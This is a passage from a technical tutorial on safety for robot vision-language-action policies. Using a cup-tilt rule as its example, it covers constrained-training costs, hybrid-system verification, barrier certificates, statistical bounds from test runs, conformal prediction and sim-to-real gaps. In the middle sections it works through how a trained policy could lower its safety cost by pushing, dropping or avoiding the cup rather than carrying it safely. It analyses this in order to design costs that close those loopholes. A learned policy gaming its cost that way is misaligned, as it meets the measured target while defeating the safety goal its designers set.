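| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly in each. This is good evidence that a cost limit can make a VLA policy much safer without making it less useful, although an average cost of 8.1 on the hardest task is still far from zero.

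However, the hazards in this test, unlike the cup rule, do not depend on whether the robot is holding a particular object, so the robot cannot switch off a rule by letting go. The hazards include getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile objects nearby, knocking down precariously placed ones and touching dangerous equipment.

Two later methods try to anticipate violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that Lagrangian training often leaves some violations or makes policies too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate from camera images whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. Training focuses on the task inside that region and on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. In the cup example, training could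 use such an estimate to penalize a grasp that puts the wrist near its limit, several seconds before the cup leans.

*SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video model to predict the future safety costs of the robot's actions and trains the policy on those predictions. This could reduce real spills during training. On a physical arm, an action filter could also prevent spills, but each correction it makes should add to the safety cost so that the policy doesn't learn to rely on the filter.

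### How the cost can discourage holding the cup

The average cost of the cup rule is roughly a product:

cost per run = grasps per run × steps per hold × share of those steps with too much tilt

The engineer wants training to reduce the last factor, but reducing either of the others also lowers the cost. Suppose the robot holds the cup for 100 steps and tilts it too far in 10 of them, for a cost of 10. To meet a limit of 2, it could learn to carry the cup more steadily. It could also push the cup across the table in four runs out of five and carry it as badly as before in the fifth, for an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2.

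Pushing can score higher than carrying even when it often fails. If delivering the cup earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.05, a carry that always succeeds at a cost of 10 scores 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, leaving out the constant term λb. Pushing that succeeds in only 60% of runs scores 0.6. A steady carry with a cost of 2 would score 0.9, but training has to find it first, and pushing may be easier to find.

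Letting go early also lowers the cost. If the fingers open as soon as the tilt passes 15°, the policy incurs cost for one step, and the cup then falls over without adding more. A policy might also exploit gaps in the phase detector, such as the one-finger carry described earlier, which would incur no cost at any angle.

### Changing the incentive

The table compares four ways to calculate the cost for five behaviours. Each run lasts 200 steps. "With memory" means the constrained phase continues until the cup stands upright on a surface, as in the weak-until formula, so a cup lying on its side adds 1 at every step. The dropped cup falls at step 120 and lies there for the remaining 80 steps.

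| Behaviour | Cost per run | Cost per grasp | Cost per run, with memory | Cost per lift, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the cup as before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Carries it more steadily | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pushes it in four runs out of five | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Drops it at the first excessive tilt | 1 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Grasps it five times but lifts it only once | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

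With a limit of 2, only the steady carry meets the limit under all four calculations. Dividing the cost by the number of grasps removes the benefit of occasional pushing, but it lets the robot lower its average cost by making pointless grasps. Counting only grasps that lift the cup clear of the table prevents this, and the memory gives dropping the cup a high cost.

A limit on cost per lift also fits the standard training method. The constraint

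E[total cost − 2 × number of lifts] ≤ 0

is again a limit on an average. Each lift earns a credit of 2, so a carry that stays within the limit adds nothing to the penalty and the robot gains nothing by avoiding it. A bad carry still scores worse than no carry, and a robot that never lifts the cup satisfies the constraint vacuously. The reward therefore has to require a lift, unless pushing is acceptable. If it is, the cost should cover the cup's own tilt during the push as well.

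A cup that falls 10 cm and lands upright adds almost nothing to the cost, even with memory. The release rule described earlier can cover this case by adding a fixed penalty whenever the robot's hold ends before a surface supports the cup. The penalty must exceed the cost the robot avoids by letting go. If dropping the cup avoids ten steps of tilt, a penalty of 20 will deter the robot but 1 will not.

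Memory complicates training because the cost now depends on earlier events. The learning algorithm can see the same scene, with a cup on its side and an empty gripper, whether the robot dropped the cup or never touched it. Peng and colleagues point out that adding the monitor's current state to the simulator's state solves this, because together they determine the cost at each step. The training software can supply the monitor's state to the network that predicts future costs.

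Their monitor could not serve as a cost without changes, because it marks every step after the first violation as unsafe. In a 200-step run, a first violation at step 60 would add a cost of 140, and one at step 190 would add 10. The policy would learn to postpone violations, and straightening the cup after the first one would not lower the cost. It would if the monitor were re-armed after each recovery, as Huang and colleagues do for scoring. Adding a single cost at the end of a violation, as Zhang and colleagues do for sequences, has a similar weakness, because a long tilt adds no more cost than a short one.

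These incentives follow from arithmetic, but none of the experiments above tests how strongly a real policy responds to them. Peng et al. and Huang et al. both propose using their monitors as training signals, but use them only to filter demonstrations or score runs.

A team training with such a cost can check for the problem by recording lifts per run, steps per hold, the share of tilted steps and the number of unsupported releases. If the cost falls because the share of tilted steps falls, the robot is learning to carry the cup. If lifts or hold times fall instead, it may be learning to avoid the rule. The final test should also measure something the training cost never used, such as the amount of water left in the cup.

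## What can be proved or bounded before deployment

A team that has run its robot many times without a spill can make three claims. "No run broke the rule" describes the recorded runs. "The robot breaks the rule in at most 5% of carries" is a statistical claim about future runs, and it holds only if those runs resemble the tested ones. "The robot cannot break the rule" is a mathematical claim about a model of the robot, and it holds for the real arm only where the model is accurate. In their survey, Kim and colleagues similarly divide evidence into empirical, statistical and formal guarantees. They find that formal support is weak for long manipulation tasks with a lot of physical contact.

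### The cup task as a hybrid system

A proof starts from a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with a few discrete modes. Each mode has its own equations of motion and its own forbidden states.

| Mode | How the cup moves | Forbidden states | What ends the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | it stands on the table | none | the fingers close on the cup |
| Hold | it moves with the gripper | tilt above 15° | the cup stands on a surface and the fingers open |
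| Release | it stands on the tray | none | the arm reaches its rest position |

A fuller model would add a mode for a falling cup, but even this small one shows why the change from reach to hold is the hard part of the proof.

Suppose the wrist turns about a single axis and its motor can slow it by at most 200° per second every second. If the cup is at tilt θ and still tipping at ω degrees per second, it tips another ω²/400 degrees before the wrist stops. The arm can therefore keep the cup within its limit only if

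θ + ω²/400 ≤ 15°

The table applies this to three grasps, each with the wrist turning at 50° per second as the fingers close.

| Tilt of the cup at the grasp | Tilt when the wrist has stopped |
|---|---|
| 0° | 6.25° |
| 5° | 11.25° |
| 10° | 16.25° |

At 10° the cup is within its limit when grasped, but no command can keep it within that limit. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "losing set" for all such states and those that are already unsafe. Its example is a car moving too fast to brake before an obstacle.

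The proof must therefore show that the arm can stay within the limit from every state in which a grasp may occur. For an upright cup, the wrist must be turning at no more than about 77° per second when the fingers close. On a real arm, the condition also depends on the joint angles, as in the earlier example of a wrist near its limit. If some possible grasps do not meet this condition, the engineer can forbid them, for example by letting the fingers close only when the wrist is turning slowly.

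### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows sets of states through the model instead of single runs. The program starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. At each control step, it works out which actions the controller could choose anywhere in the box, then computes a new box that contains every state these actions could lead to. For example, if the tilt is between 2° and 4° and is growing at 10° to 30° per second, then 0.05 s later it is between 2.5° and 5.5°. The program also has to check the states between control steps, since the cup could tilt past its limit and back before the next step.

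At a mode change, the program takes the part of the reach-mode set in which the fingers can close on the cup. It treats the cup as attached to the gripper in those states and continues with the hold-mode equations. Because the grasp can happen at many steps, the program must follow both modes at once for a while. It often merges neighbouring boxes to save time, which adds states that the robot could never reach.

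If no box ever touches a forbidden state, the model is safe for the period analysed. Kresse and colleagues also extend this guarantee to unlimited time if, at some step, the new set of boxes lies entirely inside the previous set, because no new states can appear after that.

A failed proof does not mean that the robot is dangerous, because the boxes are deliberately too large and may touch a forbidden state that no real run would reach. Smaller boxes reduce such failures but require more computation. No program can settle every case, because exact reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems.

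When a proof fails, blocking the last action is often too late. Kresse and colleagues' procedure searches for a different action at the failing step and, if none works, moves back one step and tries again. If it gets back to the starting states without finding a safe alternative, it returns "unknown". Applied to the cup, such a search could trace an excessive tilt back to the grasp that made it unavoidable. Their controllers divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each, so the repair changes the action in only a few cells. They tested the procedure on cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car in two dimensions.

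### Barrier certificates across the grasp

A barrier certificate can prove safety without computing the reachable sets. It uses a function h for each mode, like the one in the action filter, but here the controller is already fixed and the function serves to check it. The proof has four conditions:

- h is at least zero in every starting state.
- h is negative in every forbidden state.
- While the robot stays in one mode, h never falls from zero to a negative value.
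- When the mode changes, a state with h ≥ 0 in the old mode has h ≥ 0 in the new one.

The last condition is the requirement on the grasp in another form. For the hold mode of the single-axis example, a suitable function while the cup is tipping further is

h_hold = 15 − θ − ω²/400

with angles in degrees. When the wrist brakes as hard as it can, θ grows at the rate ω while ω²/400 shrinks at the same rate, so h_hold stays constant. A controller that brakes fully whenever h_hold reaches zero therefore never lets it become negative. A second function covers tipping in the opposite direction.

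Suppose the engineer proves that, in the reach mode, the wrist always turns at less than 50° per second when the fingers close and the cup never leans by more than 5°. The smallest possible value of h_hold at the grasp is then 15 − 5 − 6.25 = 3.75, and the change of mode is safe. If the cup may lean by up to 10°, the smallest value is −1.25 and the certificate fails, even though both modes are safe on their own.

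The engineer still has to find suitable functions, which is easy for one axis and much harder for seven joints, a gripper and a cup that can slip.

### The size of controller that current tools can verify

An annual comparison of verification tools shows that these methods are far from being able to verify a VLA policy. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports how four tools performed on 12 benchmark problems in which a neural network controls a moving system. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one became several times faster on some of them.

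One of the larger problems is a quadrotor with 12 state variables, whose network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Proving that the quadrotor reaches and keeps its target height over five seconds took one tool 33 seconds and another 58 minutes. A third could not complete the proof, although the controller appeared to work in its simulations. No tool verified the spacecraft docking problem as specified. Only one verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, and it did so for a range of starting states shrunk to 40% of its original size in every dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the pole problem is hard partly because the controller acts 50 times a second and each step adds some error to the computed sets.

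Switching between modes adds further work to verification. One benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system that has nine networks and selects one according to the last advice it gave the pilot. Two of the tools had no built-in support for this switching, so their developers wrote special programs for it.

Training can make a network easier to verify. On a navigation task, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states. But both networks had only two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The policies in the household benchmark receive colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, each containing 196,608 numbers. To verify such a policy, an engineer would also need a model of every image that the camera might produce for each position of the cup, including reflections and shadows.

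### Proofs about the action filter

Most proofs for robots with VLA policies therefore cover a smaller component that determines the final action. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) separates a safety module from the large model, which still handles perception and task reasoning. Verification finds the regions of the module's input space where its output is guaranteed to meet the safety rules. In the experiments, a shield built from these results prevented every violation and seldom overrode the policy. The guarantee starts at the module's inputs, so it does not cover earlier perception errors.

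*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) treats the VLA policy as a black box. Its filter encloses the gripper and each object in its own ellipsoid and changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the gripper's ellipsoid clear of the obstacles. If no safe action exists, the robot makes an emergency stop. A proof that a full cup won't spill would also have to cover the braking in that stop.

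Tölle and colleagues state that their layer needs the robot's current state as well as the motion model and the constraint formulas, and that its guarantee depends on the program evaluating the constraints correctly. In their tests, they drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves so that the boxes would be reliable. The experiments therefore support the layer's handling of known obstacles, but they provide little evidence about a robot that has to find the obstacles on its own.

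A proof for the cup filter depends on similar assumptions about the phase detector, the cup's pose and the robot's motion, and their combined effect can be large. The table shows how fast the wrist may turn at the moment of the grasp in the single-axis example. It starts with an upright cup and adds one source of error at a time. The wrist is assumed to keep turning at the same speed during the detector's delay.

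| Errors that the proof allows for | Fastest safe rotation at the grasp |
|---|---|
| None | 77° per second |
| The detector is up to 0.25 s late | 42° per second |
| The tilt estimate is also wrong by up to 5° | 31° per second |
| The wrist also brakes only half as hard as the model predicts | 26° per second |

Including these errors makes the robot slower and the proof more likely to apply to it. But no allowance for delay covers a grasp that the detector misses completely, or a cup that slides round in the fingers when the model assumes a rigid hold.

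If the proof is correct, the robot can violate the constraint only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. The team can test those assumptions directly, which is often easier than waiting for spills. For example, it can measure the detector's delay over several hundred grasps of empty cups.

### What a clean test shows

Such measurements give a statistical bound. If each run has the same probability p of a violation and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the exact 95% upper bound:

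p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If the true rate were above the bound, a test would show this few violations less than 5% of the time. This is weaker than saying the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would also require an assumption about how likely each possible rate was before the test.

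Suppose a team records 300 runs without breaking the cup rule, but the gripper held the cup in only 60 of them. The other 240 satisfied the rule vacuously and contain no information about carrying. Counting all 300 runs would give an upper bound of about 1% on the violation rate, but the bound per run with a grasp is about 5%.

The 1% figure still holds across all runs as long as the robot still grasps the cup in only a fifth of them. If further training raises that share to 90% without making the carries safer, up to 4.4% of all runs could break the rule. A bound per grasping run is easier to reuse because it does not depend on how often the robot picks up the cup.

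Before fine-tuning, π0.5 completed 165 runs of Peng and colleagues' Clutter tasks without a violation, which suggests an upper bound of 1.8% on the violation rate. But the robot touched a relevant object in only 30 of those runs, and the bound for runs with such contact is 9.5%. That bound assumes the 30 runs were independent, which they may not have been, because the 165 runs consisted of 55 tasks repeated three times each.

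The bound also assumes that the team decided in advance which runs to count. Suppose five versions of a policy each break the rule in 5% of carries. Each version has about a 4.6% chance of completing 60 carries without a violation, so there is about a 21% chance that at least one of them will. If the team reports only that version, its testing does not support the bound. If one of 60 carries breaks the rule, the exact bound rises to 7.7%. Fixing the policy and repeating only the failed run does not give the fixed policy 60 clean carries, because the other 59 runs tested the old policy.

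Testing alone cannot show that a learned policy is as reliable as an industrial safety function. Demonstrating less than one dangerous failure per million hours in the same way would take three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one robot.

### Several grasps in one rollout

Counting grasps instead of runs does not justify a tighter bound, because grasps in the same run are not independent. If the robot grasps the cup five times in each of 60 runs and all 300 grasps are clean, 3/300 gives a bound of 1%, but only if the grasps are independent. The five grasps in a run share the same cup, lighting, camera position and table layout, so if a reflection makes the policy misjudge the cup's position, it may do so all five times. The grasps can also affect one another, since a robot often grasps again because its first attempt went badly, and a cup that has already spilled is less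 likely to spill again.

Survey statisticians use a simple approximation for data that come in groups. With k grasps per run, the number of independent grasps that would give about the same information is

n_eff = total grasps / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between grasps in the same run. For 300 grasps in groups of five, n_eff is 300 if r = 0, 100 if r = 0.5 and 60 if r = 1. The bound is then about 1%, 3% or 5%. A test without violations provides no way to estimate r, so the cautious choice is to count runs.

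Runs can also be correlated. Thirty runs with the cup in the same place mainly measure how much the policy varies in that one scene. To support a claim about a whole kitchen, the team has to choose a new scene for each run from the range of scenes the robot will encounter there.

### Conformal prediction

The bounds above apply to the robot's overall record. A monitor that warns of a violation during a carry needs an error allowance for its prediction in that particular run. Conformal prediction provides one, whatever method made the prediction.

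For the cup, a prediction program can estimate at the start of a hold how close the cup will come to its limit. It predicts the margin of the weak-until formula, in degrees. The team then collects n calibration runs with a grasp and computes for each one

error = predicted margin − actual margin

A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic. The team sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Call this value C. For a new run under the same conditions,

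probability(actual margin ≥ predicted margin − C) ≥ 95%

With 99 calibration runs, C is the 95th smallest error, say 4°. If the program predicts a margin of 6° for the next carry, the monitor can use 2° as a lower bound and let the robot continue. If it predicts 3°, the lower bound is −1° and the robot should slow down or put the cup back. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the method gives no finite bound at this level.

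The guarantee holds even if the prediction program is inaccurate. An inaccurate program only makes C larger, so the monitor stops the robot more often. But the 95% is an average over all runs, so if a tenth of the runs involve a very full cup, the bound could fail in half of those and still meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also allows 5% of all runs to be both approved and unsafe, so the share of approved runs that are safe can be lower than 95%. If the monitor approves only a fifth of the runs, as many as a quarter of the approved ones could break the rule. If the monitor updates its prediction at every step, the error for each calibration run should be the largest one at any step, so that a single value of C covers the whole carry.

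All of this relies on exchangeability, which means that the new run could have been any one of the calibration runs. A different cup, a moved camera or an updated policy can break this assumption. Letting the monitor stop the robot can also break it if the monitor did not intervene during calibration. Suppose 5% of the calibration errors exceed 4° and 30% exceed 1°. If a new camera position makes every prediction 3° more optimistic, the bound fails in 30% of runs instead of 5%, and the monitor gives no sign of the change. The team has to calibrate again after each such change and watch for unplanned ones.

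### From simulation to the physical robot

The most important change of conditions is often the step from simulation to hardware. Peng and colleagues compared the two in twelve matched conditions, each with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs. They tested three fine-tuned policies on one Clutter task and a shortened Cabinet task that ended once the robot had opened the drawer and its path was clear. Each task had a familiar version and a changed one, in which the target looked different or the objects were in different places.

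Across the twelve conditions, the simulated and physical rates correlated at 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but at 0.09 for violations. The table gives the number of runs with a violation, first out of 30 in simulation and then out of 30 on the physical robot.

| Policy | Clutter, familiar | Clutter, changed | Cabinet, familiar | Cabinet, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 19 |
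| π0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 9 / 4 | 6 / 14 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 16 | 12 / 21 | 9 / 4 |

In the Clutter task, none of the 180 simulated runs broke a rule. If treated as independent trials, these runs would give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the violation rate, but 57 of the 180 physical runs (32%) had a violation. A bound from physical runs can also stop holding when the scene changes. On the real arm, π0.5 broke no rules in 30 runs in the familiar scene, which gives a bound of 9.5% for that scene. After the target's appearance or the objects' positions changed, it broke a rule in 57% of runs.

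The correlation of 0.09 comes from only twelve conditions, and its ordinary 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the data do not establish that simulated violation rates are useless in general. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because a human operator scored the physical runs and an automatic monitor scored the simulated ones. An operator may count a knock that the simulator's predicates don't cover, or miss a short one that they would detect. But scoring is unlikely to explain all of the difference between 0 and 53 violations in the 90 runs of the changed Clutter task.

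The simulation was still useful for choosing between policies, because it ranked the three by safe success in the same order as tests on the physical robot in all four combinations of task and version. A team can therefore use simulation to select a policy and to inject faults that would be dangerous on a real arm, but it should measure the violation rate on the physical robot, in the scenes where the robot will work.

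### A record of the safety claim

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The one-page record below describes an invented test of the cup robot.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot breaks the cup rule in at most 4.9% of runs with a grasp (95% confidence) |
| Type of claim | Statistical, with a separate proof for the action filter |
| System tested | Policy, filter and phase detector, each with its version number; model of arm and gripper |
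| Rule | G(*held* → (*level* W *released*)), with the definition of each predicate |
| Limit and its basis | 15° of tilt, for water up to 8 cm deep and acceleration up to 2 m/s² |
| Conditions | Physical arm, one type of cup, new table layout for each run, daylight and lamplight |
| Counts | 300 runs, 60 with a grasp, 0 violations; 240 runs without a grasp excluded |
| Unit of counting | One run, however many grasps it contains |
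| Who or what judged the runs | Orientation sensor on the cup; a person reviewed all 60 videos without seeing the sensor's result |
| Phase detector | No delay above 0.25 s in 400 separate test grasps, so at most 0.75% of grasps exceed it (95% confidence) |
| What the proof covers | The filter keeps the tilt within 15° if the hold starts inside the permitted set |
| What the proof assumes | Detector delay up to 0.25 s, tilt error up to 5°, braking of at least 100° per second every second, no slip in the grip |
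| Known gaps | Injected faults showed that the rule misses a splash from hard braking and a cup knocked over after release |
| Earlier versions tested | Two, with 3 violations in 41 runs with a grasp and 1 in 55 |
| What ends the claim | A new policy version, cup, gripper or camera position, or a higher fill level |
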